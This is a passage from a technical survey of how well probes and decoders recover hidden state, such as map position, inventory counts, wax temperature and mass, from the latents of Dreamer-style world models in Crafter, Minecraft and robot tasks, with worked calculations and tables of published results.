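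The errors suggest that the target is a running count of episodes. At the first stage, the root-mean-square error was 75.6 and the mean absolute error was 65.9. These are close to the standard deviation (262/√12, or 75.6) and mean absolute deviation (262/4, or 65.5) of a target spread evenly from 0 to 262. Steps since the start of an episode would be unlikely to spread so evenly, because every episode passes through the early steps and only long ones reach the late steps.

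If the target was the episode number, the near-zero scores should be expected from any model. The images and actions indicate whether the agent is in its 50th or 200th episode only indirectly, through its improving play.

If the target was time within the episode, the zero for z_t would be strange, because the daylight in the image partly indicates the time. Daylight in Crafter follows a 300-step cycle, brightest at step 60 and darkest at step 210. Under the formula in the source code, a linear prediction of time from the daylight level would explain nearly four-fifths of the variance over the first 262 steps. Brightness affects every pixel, so the reconstruction loss strongly favours storing brightness.

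### How far training had gone

The amount of training is uncertain too. The text gives a total of 16 million steps, while the tables label their rows 1.1 and 1.6 without a unit. If the unit is ten million steps, the 1.6 label matches the total in the text. But 9,712 samples taken every 100 steps cover only 971,200 steps, which fits a unit of one million better.

The difference matters because DreamerV3 plays much better after longer training. Crafter's score is a geometric mean of the success rates on 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or defeating a zombie, and human experts reach 50.5 per cent. Hafner's scoreboard lists DreamerV3 at 14.5 per cent after one million steps. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports scores after 10 million steps of 34.9 per cent for a medium-sized version and 39.6 per cent for a very large one. So Nonaka and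 colleagues may have probed either a fairly weak agent or a much stronger one.

### What a sound repetition needs

Crafter's recorder can save every image, action and player position in an episode. Researchers would run the frozen world model through each episode from the start, feeding in the recorded actions, and store h_t and z_t at each step. They would fit the probes on some episodes and test them on others, so that no test map appears in the fitting data.

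Displacement from the start is the right target for movement. Crafter's starting point is fixed, so displacement is equivalent to the map coordinates. With random starting points, a repeat of the experiment would need to subtract the starting coordinates from the current ones. Random starts would also make it harder to pass the test by using visible map edges, because the same edge would correspond to different displacements in different episodes.

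The repetition also needs the two usual controls, which apply the same probe to a latent computed from the current image alone and to the latent of an untrained RSSM. Scoring the probe separately on images without a map edge would show how much the edges contribute to its score.

The probe target for time should be the number of steps since the episode began. Steps 100 and 400 have the same daylight, so the useful test is whether a probe on h_t can distinguish the first day from the second when a probe on the image can't.

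Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) followed much of this design in three simple control tasks in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They recorded 1,000 new episodes per task with random actions, replayed them through DreamerV3 and two other kinds of world model, and kept whole episodes together in an 80/20 split. They trained four copies of each model and used a probe fitted to shuffled targets as a control. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7 per cent of the control's error. They didn't include Crafter, and their control measures chance performance, so it can't replace an image-only baseline.

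### Later work in Crafter-like games

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a repetition for DreamerV3 in Crafter or in *Craftax* (2024), a benchmark that adds elements of the dungeon game NetHack to Crafter's rules. Comparisons of agents in these games mostly report rewards, which don't show whether an agent represents its position on the map. For example, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* that DreamerV3 earned 53.2 per cent of the maximum reward on Craftax-Classic, compared with 65.0 per cent for humans and 69.7 per cent for their own agent.

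The closest probing study concerns an agent without a world model. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built a foraging game on Craftax with a 96-by-96-cell map. Their agent used a 512-unit GRU, and ridge probes on its hidden state predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than a baseline based on average movement, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. They fitted the probes on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter, so few test frames were close in time to training frames, but both came from the same map.

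This result depended on an extra training loss that made the network predict its own position. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the loss, the probes did no better than chance, and the agent performed worse on large maps but not on small ones. A GRU of this size can therefore track position when it is trained to predict it, but it did not learn to do so from reward alone. DreamerV3's GRU also learns from predicting images, which may make it more likely to track movement.

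## Inventory in Crafter and Minecraft

Every Crafter image shows the player's inventory but not the player's coordinates. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 receives the inventory as a list of numbers along with the image, and its decoder learns to reproduce those numbers. An inventory probe would therefore test whether the latents encode information read from pixels in Crafter, but information supplied directly as numbers in Minecraft. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a probe for either game, so the evidence has to come from training losses, agents' scores and predicted images.

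### Icons and digits in Crafter

Hafner's source code for Crafter draws 16 quantities in two rows below the map. Four are the player's health, food, drink and energy, and the rest are materials and tools. Each quantity has a fixed cell of 7 by 7 pixels, which holds a 5 by 5 icon and a 4 by 4 digit that partly covers the icon. The maximum quantity is 9, and the cell is black when the quantity is zero.

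Gaining the first piece of wood changes up to 32 pixels, because both the icon and the digit appear. Each later piece changes at most 16. A latent could therefore record that the player has wood without recording how much.

Storing the exact count should usually lower the loss as well. Suppose two digits differ in four pixels, by the full range of brightness in all three colour channels. Drawing the wrong one adds ½ × 12 × 1² = 6 nats to the loss in every frame, while specifying one of ten values takes at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At half the contrast, the error adds 1.5 nats per frame, so the total exceeds 2.3 nats after two frames. Counts often stay the same for much longer, so storing them reduces the total loss once h_t can carry them forward.

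The inventory also stays readable at night, when the game darkens the landscape and adds noise to it. Since the current image always shows every count, a probe on posterior latents would test perception rather than memory.

### Numbers beside the image in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues reward DreamerV3 for 12 milestones in Minecraft, from the first log to a diamond. Besides a 64 by 64 image, the agent receives these inputs:

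| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Current count of each item | 391 |
| Highest count of each item so far in the episode | 391 |
| Equipped item (a single 1 among zeros) | 393 |
| Health, hunger and breath | 3 |

The sizes come from the environment's documentation, PyPI's *Minecraft Diamond Env*. The DreamerV3 paper gives a rounder figure of over 400 items.

One three-layer network encodes these numbers and another decodes them. Both use a compressed scale,

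symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1),

on which a count of 1 becomes 0.69 and a count of 64 becomes 4.17. If f is the decoder's output and y the true count, the loss is ½(f − symlog(y))². Reconstruction as a whole has a weight of 1, and the paper lists no separate weights for the image and the numbers.

The compressed scale makes some mistakes much cheaper than others:

| True count | Decoded count | Added loss per step |
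|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 nats |
| 4 | 3 | 0.025 nats |
| 64 | 63 | 0.0001 nats |

An error of 0.1 on this scale turns 4 items into 4.5 but 64 items into 71. In Crafter, confusing 8 with 9 can add as much to the reconstruction loss as confusing 1 with 2. Minecraft's numeric inputs make every count a training target, but they penalize inexact counts less than Crafter's digits do.

Reward prediction strengthens the training signal for inventory counts where the exact number matters. A furnace takes eight cobblestones, and decoding 7 instead of 8 adds only 0.007 nats per step to the loss. But if the model doesn't distinguish having enough cobblestones from having too few, and assigns equal probability to success and failure, the reward loss on the crafting step is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This applies only to the first furnace in an episode, since later ones give no reward.

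### The decoder as a built-in readout

One can read DreamerV3's Minecraft inventory by applying the trained decoder to h_t and z_t, then undoing the compression. The decoder was trained jointly with the rest of the world model, so a good score would show that training had worked as intended. A separate probe that recovered the number of logs would add little further evidence.

The built-in readout could still be useful to an overseer because it also turns imagined latents into item counts. It is not known how accurate those counts remain after several steps without observations, and the DreamerV3 paper reports no inventory scores.

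Researchers could make a Minecraft probe informative by retraining the model with the inventory among the encoder's inputs but not among the decoder's targets. The README for DreamerV3's code, copied at ecosyste.ms, describes separate settings for inputs and targets. A probe on the retrained model would show which inventory counts the latent retains because they help predict images and rewards.

In Crafter, the decoder outputs an image. A person can read an inventory count from it if the digit is sharp. A probe could also test whether h_t and z_t represent that count in a simple form.

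Agents without a decoder would make a stronger test. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) trains an RSSM on Crafter without reconstructing images. It compares the model's Crafter score with those of DreamerV3, MuDreamer and DreamerPro, another decoder-free agent, each after one million interactions with the game. Fitting the same inventory probe to all four would show whether the latent can hold exact counts without the pixel loss.

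Researchers can compare pixels with numbers within one game. The library EnvPool offers Craftax-Classic, a close copy of Crafter, either as a 63 by 63 image or as 1,345 numbers. But the numeric version replaces the map as well as the inventory. To isolate the inventory, researchers would need to keep the image and add only the item counts, which Crafter already reports separately for analysis.

Any probe for inventory counts needs a baseline that copies the previous count. If the amount of wood changes once in 50 steps, copying is right 98 per cent of the time. For rare items such as diamonds, guessing zero every time is also nearly always right. Scoring the probe only on the steps where a count changes would avoid both problems.

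### Crafting a pickaxe

Making a wooden pickaxe in Crafter uses one piece of wood and requires a table in one of the eight cells around the player. The same action can have four outcomes:

| Before the action | Wood afterwards | Pickaxes afterwards | Reward for crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in reach, 3 wood, no pickaxe yet | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Table in reach, 3 wood, one pickaxe | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Table in reach, no wood, no pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
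| No table in reach, 3 wood, no pickaxe | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the prior should predict a z_t from which the decoder draws a 2 beside the wood and a new pickaxe icon with a 1. The last image showed both the table and the wood, so the model must have learned the game's rules to make this prediction, but it doesn't need a long memory.

Other changes are harder to predict. Food falls by one every 26 steps while the player is awake and doesn't eat, but no image shows the timer, so h_t would have to track the elapsed time. Collecting a sapling from grass succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so an accurate model should imagine a sapling in about one attempt in ten, and a single mismatch with the real count isn't evidence of a fault.

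If a rollout fails to subtract the wood used for the pickaxe, and the player had only one piece, the model may then predict that the player makes a wooden sword from the same piece and earns another reward of 1. The real game would not allow this. The decoder or a probe would show the error as soon as the pickaxe appeared, while the reward head would show it only when the imagined player used the wood again.

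The prior can also produce contradictory inventories because it draws the categorical variables of z_t independently given h_t. Suppose one variable encodes the loss of wood and another the new pickaxe, and the model gives crafting a 50 per cent chance because h_t does not determine whether a table is in reach. Half of the draws would either use up the wood without producing a pickaxe or produce one without using any wood. Hafner and colleagues train the latents to be predictable partly so that they can be drawn independently. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* describes the same difficulty in a transformer model of Crafter, which refines its predicted tokens over several decoding steps to keep them consistent.

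DreamerV3 adds a smaller source of error by mixing 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable. If a single variable with 64 classes held the wood count, even an otherwise perfect prior would draw the wrong class about once in 100 steps, and at least once in about 14 per cent of 15-step rollouts. A copy of the count in h_t could correct the error. Averaging a probe's output over several rollouts would help distinguish these random errors from mistaken predictions.

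In Minecraft, a wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks, and DreamerV3 crafts it with a single action. An agent that starts with five planks and four sticks ends up with two of each and one pickaxe. The highest pickaxe count so far also rises from 0 to 1, but the equipped item stays the same until the agent equips the new tool.

A wrong count in an imagined inventory would appear as a wrong number. If the latent makes it equally likely that the player has one pickaxe or none, the best output is halfway between 0 and 0.69 on the compressed scale, which decodes to 0.41 pickaxes. An overseer could also check imagined inventories against the game's rules. For example, planks can't become a pickaxe without sticks, and an item's current count can't exceed its recorded maximum.

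### Evidence from scores and predicted images

DreamerV3's success in Minecraft is indirect evidence that its latents hold useful inventory information. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps, and all ten found at least one diamond during training. By the end, they obtained diamonds in 0.4 per cent of episodes. The actor receives only h_t and z_t, and it has to collect some materials several times before it can craft the next tool. This would be very hard unless the latents encoded at least roughly what the agent was carrying.

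The actor also learned from imagined rollouts, so the predicted effects of crafting must have been accurate enough for it to learn something from them. But during play, observations from the real game correct the latent at every step, and an agent can succeed even if many of the inventory counts it imagines are wrong.

The paper's open-loop test in Minecraft gives the model five frames and the full action sequence, then shows 45 predicted images, which cover 2.25 seconds at 20 steps per second. The decoder could also have predicted the inventory at each of those steps, and comparing these predictions with the recorded inventories would require no new probe.

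### Dreamer 4's interaction tests

The best published measurements of how well world models predict Minecraft's object interactions come from Dreamer 4, a transformer rather than an RSSM. Hafner and colleagues had a person use a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside several world models, starting each task from the same image in every model. The tasks included digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat, looking away from an object and back, and using crafting tables and furnaces.

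| Model | Video it can draw on | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 seconds | 14 of 16 |
| Oasis, large version | 1.6 seconds | 5 of 16 |
| Oasis, small version | 1.6 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 second | 0 of 16 |

In the large Oasis model, the player could place torches and open a door, but after the player placed a few blocks of a wall, the model generated large structures that nobody had built. In Dreamer 4, the player could build the wall in the correct shape.

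An agent can complete a task even if its world model gets some item counts wrong. Dreamer 4 generated the inventory, crafting and furnace screens correctly, but items in them were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and Hafner and colleagues name imprecise inventory predictions as one of its main weaknesses. Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 receives only images, at 360 by 640 pixels. It therefore has to learn the inventory from pixels, as in Crafter, without numeric targets for item counts such as the number of planks.

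The world model's imagined inventories were still accurate enough to be useful. Hafner and colleagues first trained a policy to copy human players, then improved it inside the world model with the transformer frozen. Over 1,000 episodes in the real game, the success rate for iron ore rose only from 62.9 to 66.7 per cent, but the rate for iron pickaxes rose from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent. Among episodes that reached iron ore, the share that produced an iron pickaxe rose from 27 to 43 per cent. Much of the gain came in the steps after reaching iron ore, which include smelting and crafting with the mouse, although the player also has to gather more ore during them.

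These results can't show how well DreamerV3's h_t and z_t track an inventory, because DreamerV3 was not tested on the 16 tasks and the paper compares its predicted videos with Dreamer 4's only by eye.

### State outside both the image and the numbers

Some of Minecraft's state reaches DreamerV3 neither as pixels nor as numbers at a given moment. What a probe could recover depends on whether earlier observations and actions determined it:

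| State | Could the agent's history determine it? | Closest evidence for an RSSM |
|---|---|---|
| World coordinates | Only the displacement from the start | The inconclusive position probe in Crafter |
| Terrain behind the agent | Yes, if the agent has seen it | Partial wall layouts in the Memory Maze |
| Contents of a closed chest | No | None |
| Wear on a tool | Yes, by counting its uses | None |

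DreamerV3's Minecraft environment provides no coordinates or compass reading, although MineRL, the toolkit underneath it, provides a compass reading in another task (MineRL, *General Information*). As in Crafter, the model would have to add up its own movements to track its position.

DreamerV3's training sequences cover only 3.2 seconds of play, so the loss directly encourages the model to remember the terrain behind the agent only if the agent turns back within that time.

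Chest contents are a poor test of memory in this environment because none of the agent's 25 actions opens a chest. The agent could break one and collect what falls out, but until then a probe could only predict the contents from the surroundings.

Tool wear would be a better test. MineDojo's *obs space*, the documentation for another Minecraft simulator, lists each item's durability as an observation, but DreamerV3's numeric inputs omit it. A wooden pickaxe breaks after about 60 uses, and the pickaxe count then falls by one. Predicting the step at which this happens would require h_t to carry a running estimate of how many times the agent had used the tool.

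## Temperature and other hidden variables

The wear on a tool and the contents of a closed chest are both hidden from a Minecraft agent, but the agent's history determines only the wear. How much a probe can recover of a hidden variable depends on how that variable relates to the agent's past observations and actions:

| Kind of hidden variable | Example | What the latent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered | An object the agent passed earlier in a maze | Keep what an earlier image showed |
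| Inferable | An object's velocity, or its mass from how it moves when pushed | Combine several observations and actions |
| Absent | Whether an opaque bottle is full, before anyone tilts it | Nothing it does can help |

A probe can't recover an absent variable, though it can guess based on how common each value is. When a variable can be remembered or inferred, a low probe score means the model lost the information, never extracted it, or encoded it in a form the probe couldn't use.

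How much images reveal about a variable can change during an episode. The temperature of wax in a pan isn't visible in colour images while the wax looks solid, but it can be partly inferred once the wax melts. A model could also estimate the temperature from how long the wax has been on the heat, but only if it had some indication of the starting temperature.

### Wax on a hotplate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used such a pan to test what a Dreamer model represents. A robot arm held the wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C, while a colour camera and an infrared camera filmed it. Overheating was obvious in the infrared images, but the only sign of it in the colour images was some melted wax, which was often visible.

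They trained the world models on 180 trajectories in which a person moved the arm by remote control, only up and down. The models were RSSMs in the style of DreamerV3, with a deterministic state of 512 units but a Gaussian stochastic state of 32 dimensions. One model received only colour images, and another both kinds.

To measure how much an image reveals about overheating, they estimated the mutual information between the image X and the safety label Y, which is either "safe" or "unsafe":

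I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Computing H(Y | X) requires the true probability of overheating given each image, which nobody knows. Kim and colleagues therefore fitted a linear probe that outputs an estimated probability Q(Y | X). The probe's expected log loss can't be smaller than H(Y | X), so

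I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − E[−ln Q(Y | X)].

An overconfident probe has a high log loss even if most of its answers are right. To correct for this, they divided the probe's raw outputs by a constant chosen on separate calibration data. They then divided the bound by H(Y), so that a probe that always outputs the overall share of unsafe images scores 0, and one that is always right and certain scores 1.

| Input | Normalised information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
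|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |

The colour probe's accuracy of 87.0 per cent is almost as high as the infrared probe's, but it is no better than always answering "safe", because most of the images are safe. The paper doesn't give the share of unsafe images in this test, but the two accuracy figures for infrared are possible only if it is about 13 per cent or less. Always answering "safe" would then be right at least about 87 per cent of the time.

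Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on safe and unsafe images, which removes this advantage. If 10 per cent of the images were unsafe, the colour probe's two scores would mean it recognised 93 per cent of the safe images but only 32 per cent of the unsafe ones. The information measure also accounts for the probe's confidence. With the same share of unsafe images, H(Y) is 0.325 nats, and the colour probe would reduce the loss only to 0.253.

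Because the measure is a lower bound, a low value could also come from a weak probe or an encoder that discarded useful details. The test set was small too, at about four trajectories, because Kim and colleagues used 40 trajectories for the probe and kept a tenth of the data for evaluation.

### From single images to the recurrent latent

The probe's input was the encoder's embedding of a single image rather than h_t and z_t, so the wax scores don't show whether the RSSM's latent state encoded temperature inferred from earlier images and actions. The true values also came from a sensor instead of a simulator. Kim and colleagues labelled the wax unsafe when its average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, so the infrared probe only had to recover a property of the encoded image.

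A simulation in the paper's appendix partly addresses both limits. A vehicle drives on a plane with a hot region in the middle, and the simulator stores its exact heat. Infrared images show the heat directly, while colour images don't show that the vehicle has overheated until it leaves the hot region. Linear probes on single images gave a pattern similar to the wax experiment's, with normalised information of 0.182 for colour and 0.909 for infrared.

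Kim and colleagues then classified safety from the recurrent latent after five steps of history. From the published shares of right and wrong answers, one can work out how often each model was correct:

| Model | Correct on safe states | Correct on unsafe states |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 86% | 95% |
| Colour and infrared | 96% | 99% |

The colour model's balanced accuracy is about 91 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the linear probe on single colour images. The improvement can't be attributed to memory alone, because the classifier is a jointly trained nonlinear head rather than a probe, and its gradient shaped the whole world model. Five steps of history also add little here. The vehicle starts with a random heat between 0 and 1, and under the paper's equations its heat changes by at most 0.015 in five steps. While the vehicle stays in the hot region, the colour model's inputs therefore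 contain almost no information about its heat.

### Predicting whether the wax will overheat

Kim and colleagues also tested open-loop rollouts for the wax. Each model received three steps of history and then predicted the next 16 steps, a little over five seconds, from the actions alone. A jointly trained classifier labeled the imagined wax as safe or unsafe.

The colour-only model and the model with both colour and infrared cameras each recognised roughly 80 per cent of unsafe outcomes. The colour-only model wrongly classified 17 per cent of safe outcomes as unsafe, compared with less than 1 per cent for the model with infrared. Where the two disagreed, the model with infrared was right 93.5 per cent of the time. In one example, the robot lifted the pan away from the heat, but the colour-only model still predicted overheating.

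This error mattered when the robot had to protect the wax by itself. Kim and colleagues trained a safety controller inside each world model. By default, the robot left the pan on the hotplate, and the controller was supposed to take over before the wax overheated. In 20 trials per model, the controller with infrared always lifted the pan, but the colour-only controller failed to lift it in 85 per cent of them. If a model predicts that the wax will overheat whether or not the robot lifts the pan, training inside it gives a controller little incentive to lift the pan.

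The problem is more extreme with the simulated vehicle. The colour-only controller learned to stop inside the hot region, where its images could never show that it had overheated, while the controller with infrared drove out.

A latent can also hold enough information to recognise a failure but not to predict it. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A probe on colour images detected spilled rice almost perfectly, with normalised information of 0.962. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received touch readings from the gripper made this mistake only once. Both models were transformers, not RSSMs, but no architecture could recover the bottle's contents from images that don't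 reveal them.

### Infrared as a training target

Adding an infrared camera to the robot solves the problem, but Kim and colleagues also found a partial solution for a robot with only a colour camera. They trained a third model whose encoder received only colour images, but whose decoder had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images.

| Model | Open-loop F1 score | Trials in which the robot lifted the pan | Infrared brightness when the controller took over |
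|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.899 | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour input, infrared as an extra target | 0.943 | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |
| Colour and infrared input | 0.986 | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

The F1 score combines the share of outcomes predicted to be safe that were safe with the share of safe outcomes that the model recognised. The extra target closed about half the gap between the other two models. It did not make single colour images more informative, since the normalised information was 0.15, slightly lower than without the extra target.

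The controller had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it couldn't determine how hot the wax was. With infrared input, it took over at about 71°C on average, just below the limit of 72°C (a brightness of 0.75). With infrared only as a target, it took over at about 67°C, and the timing varied almost three times as much. An overseer could therefore rely on this model to compare the effects of two actions, but not to read the current temperature.

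*Reinformed Dreamer*, by Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation. If the inputs contain no information about the extra target, a decoder with a Gaussian output of fixed variance learns only the target's average. Suppose a box weighs 1 kg or 3 kg with equal probability, and nothing the agent observes depends on the weight. The decoder's best output is 2 kg every time, which gives an R² of zero. For the wax, the average depends on the robot's actions, because wax tends to be cooler after the robot has lifted it. A model can learn this difference without being able to tell how hot a particular pan is.

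### Informed Dreamer

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, had earlier applied the same idea to simulated tasks. Their Informed Dreamer is a version of DreamerV3 whose encoder receives only the agent's normal observation, while its decoder predicts additional simulator variables. The agent needs those variables only during training. In the Memory Maze, training DreamerV2's latent on object locations had raised returns in a similar way. The Informed Dreamer papers test the idea across many more tasks:

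| Tasks | What the agent observes | What the decoder predicts | Tasks with a higher final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Hike | Noisy position or altitude | Exact position and orientation | 3 of 4 |
| Velocity Control | Joint velocities | Joint positions and velocities | 13 of 18 |
| Pop Gym (memory games and control) | Part of the state | Full state | 7 of 10 |
| Flickering Atari | Game image, blank half the time | Selected variables from the game's memory | 6 of 12 |
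| Flickering Control | Camera image, blank half the time | Simulator state | 2 of 18 |

These counts overstate how decisive the results are because they include very small differences. In the pole-balancing task, for example, the return rose only from 511.6 to 513.2. Even many of the larger differences are within the variation between the five training runs.

The gains were clearest in Repeat Previous, a task that depends purely on memory. The agent sees random symbols and has to name the one it saw k steps ago. The simulator's state consists of the last k observations, so the extra loss directly trains the latent to keep them.

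| Steps to remember | Dreamer | Informed Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| 32 | −0.41 | 0.46 |
| 64 | −0.36 | 0.33 |

Old random symbols don't help predict new ones, so only the reward trains ordinary Dreamer to store them. As in the Memory Maze, the architecture could store more information than it learned to store under ordinary training.

Extra targets can also hurt learning. In the Mountain Hike, Lambrechts and colleagues replaced the true orientation with a random, uninformative one, and the agent learned more slowly than one without any extra target. In Flickering Control, predicting the simulator state nearly always hurt, probably because there was little to gain: even when half of the images are blank, the last visible one shows roughly where everything is. Lambrechts and colleagues also suspect that the state was hard to predict, and that learning to predict it interfered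 with learning the task.

Their follow-up paper notes that the method's training objective is a lower bound on the probability of the extra variables, and that this bound is loose whenever the encoder's observation lacks information about them. The paper concludes that the Informed Dreamer doesn't benefit from targets that contain more information about the state than the observation does. That seems too strong for Repeat Previous, where the current observation doesn't show the earlier symbols but the agent's history contains all of them. The argument applies better to variables that are missing from the history too.

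The Reinformed Dreamer adds a second encoder that receives the extra variables during training. The prior learns to match this encoder, and the ordinary encoder learns to match the prior. In the box example, half of the imagined rollouts could then contain a 1 kg box and the other half a 3 kg box, instead of a 2 kg box that never occurs. The actual weight would remain unknown. The new agent matched or beat both Dreamer and the Informed Dreamer in all but four of the environments tested, and training took about 20 per cent longer.

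All of these comparisons report returns. Neither paper reports how accurately the decoder or a separate probe recovered the hidden variables.

### Mass, friction and motor strength

An agent can't see an object's mass or the friction of the floor, but it can infer them by acting and observing the result. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) tested DreamerV2 on five control tasks in which such quantities varied. The agents received numerical measurements instead of images.

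One version added a head that predicted the hidden quantity from h_t and z_t, and backpropagated the head's loss into the latent. PrivilegedDreamer also used a separate recurrent network to estimate the quantity from the raw measurements. The world model received this network's estimate, while the actor and critic received the head's prediction.

| Task and hidden quantity | DreamerV2 | With jointly trained head | PrivilegedDreamer |
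|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, floor friction | 716 | 672 | 766 |
| Pendulum, mass | 289 | 260 | 563 |
| Throwing, mass of the ball | 706 | 708 | 789 |
| Sorting, mass of the object | 168 | 88 | 555 |
| Point mass, motor strength | 488 | 481 | 670 |
| Average reward | 473 | 442 | 669 |

The head alone did not improve the average reward, and its estimates were poor. For the pendulum and the point mass, the estimates settled on wrong values within an episode. PrivilegedDreamer's estimates came within 5 per cent of the true value after a few steps.

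If a head that shapes the latent can't recover the pendulum's mass reliably, a probe on an unmodified DreamerV2 would probably do no better, though Byrd and colleagues did not fit one. They argue that an RSSM captures hidden parameters poorly unless training makes them explicit. Part of the reason may be that a different mass can change a movement only slightly, and such fine detail has to pass through z_t to reach h_t. The separate network doesn't have this bottleneck.

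Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, did use frozen probes, but on JEPAs. In their simulator, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. An object that glides freely at speed v(0) slows down according to

v(t) = v(0) e^(−γt),

where γ is the drag. Two speeds are therefore enough to calculate it: if the speed halves in half a second, γ is ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4. Stiffness hardly affects the motion but changes the peak force on contact, so a touch sensor reveals it much better than a camera.

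Tan and colleagues also trained a recurrent network directly on the observations to estimate how much information was available. For stiffness, this network reached an R² of 0.78. Linear probes on the world models gave very different results depending on what each model had learned to predict:

| Inputs | Prediction targets | R² for stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Future latents | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion and touch | Future latents | −0.01 |
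| Images | Future latents and touch | 0.43 |
| Images, finger motion and touch | Future latents, finger motion and touch | 0.50 |

Giving the model touch readings did not change the probe's results unless the model also had to predict them. A standard RSSM meets this condition for any sensor the agent has, because its decoder reconstructs everything the encoder receives, but decoder-free versions of Dreamer may not.

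Even in the model that predicted touch, a linear probe reached an R² of only 0.29 for mass and 0.12 for drag during contact. But when objects glided freely, the same model predicted shorter glides as drag increased, at almost exactly the right rate. A linear probe can therefore miss a hidden parameter that the model's predictions depend on.

### An opponent's strategy

An agent can also infer another player's strategy from how that player moves. In *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, Wong (2026) trained agents to escape from three predators that switch at random between chasing the agent and intercepting it. The agent can observe where the predators are, but not which strategy each is following, so it can recognise a new strategy only after the predator starts to move differently.

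Wong compared a version of DreamerV3 with Gaussian latents to one that follows two imagined states in parallel. The two-state version scored 4.5 per cent better, with 28 per cent lower variance. The ordinary agent tended to freeze for a moment when a predator changed strategy, which Wong attributes to the Gaussian latent averaging two incompatible futures. But a nonlinear decoder could turn positive values of a Gaussian variable into a chase and negative values into an interception, so a Gaussian latent doesn't force the model to predict the average. The gain was also small compared with the variation between the five training runs, and a version with four imagined states did worse than the better ordinary agent.

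Wong measured the agents' behaviour but did not probe their latents. Since the simulator records every switch, a probe could test how many steps pass before the new strategy can be decoded from h_t and z_t. This probe would have to outperform the same probe given only the predators' last few positions, because those alone may be enough to tell a chase from an interception.

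## Body positions in imagined rollouts

PlaNet's open-loop diagnostics suggested that body positions stay readable in latents computed without images, but Hafner and colleagues published no scores. Julia Berger, Bernd Frauenknecht, Sebastian Trimpe and Bastian Leibe measured the error directly in *Biased Dreams*. From familiar starting states, the decoded positions were accurate while the model received images. In purely imagined rollouts, they drifted increasingly far from the real positions, and a common measure of model uncertainty did not reveal the error.

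### Decoding the body and replaying the actions

Berger and colleagues trained Dreamer agents on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run. Some agents had a Gaussian z_t and others a categorical one, but the categorical version left out most of the other changes in DreamerV2 and V3. They did five training runs per task with each type of latent, each lasting a million environment steps.

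An added head with three layers of 300 units predicts the body's true state from the latent. It was trained together with the world model, so accurate readings show what an RSSM latent can carry with this extra training. An ordinary Dreamer latent may not contain as much, even though the agents' returns hardly changed. The drift is harder to dismiss, because it appeared even though training had pushed the latents to encode the body.

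Berger and colleagues trained the head to output the sine and cosine of each joint angle, which the function arctan2 then converts back into an angle. Angles of 359° and 1° describe almost the same posture, but their average is 180°, which points the opposite way. A head that was trained on raw angles and couldn't tell these two apart would output 180°. Sine and cosine change smoothly through a full turn, and averaging them for 359° and 1° gives 0° after conversion.

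The head also leaves out the agent's x-position, which for the running robots is the distance travelled. The camera follows these robots, so no image shows their absolute position, and a uniform track has the same physics everywhere. Small errors in speed would also accumulate in the predicted distance, and the total could be much larger than the errors in posture. These reasons don't apply to Cartpole, where the camera is fixed and the reward depends on the cart's position.

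To measure the error, Berger and colleagues let the actor choose actions from imagined latents for 50 steps and decoded the body positions at each step. They then ran the same actions in the simulator from the same start and took the mean absolute difference between decoded and true positions. For example, if the head gives a torso height of 1.1 metres and a knee angle of 0.5 radians, and the true values are 1.2 and 0.8, the error is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Because this average mixes metres and radians, its size has no direct physical meaning, and how it changes over a rollout is more informative.

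Each action lasts two simulator steps, so a rollout covers a tenth of an episode. It is more than three times as long as the 15-step rollouts Dreamer normally uses to train its actor.

### Growing error and low disagreement

For comparison, Berger and colleagues decoded rollouts in which the model receives a real image at every step and predicts only one step ahead. They also trained an ensemble of five small networks to predict the next deterministic state from the current latent and action. The predictions of such networks tend to differ more where training data was scarce, so researchers use this disagreement as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

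The same measure determined which starts counted as familiar. For each training run, Berger and colleagues chose the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and ran ten rollouts from each. Gaussian and categorical latents gave similar results:

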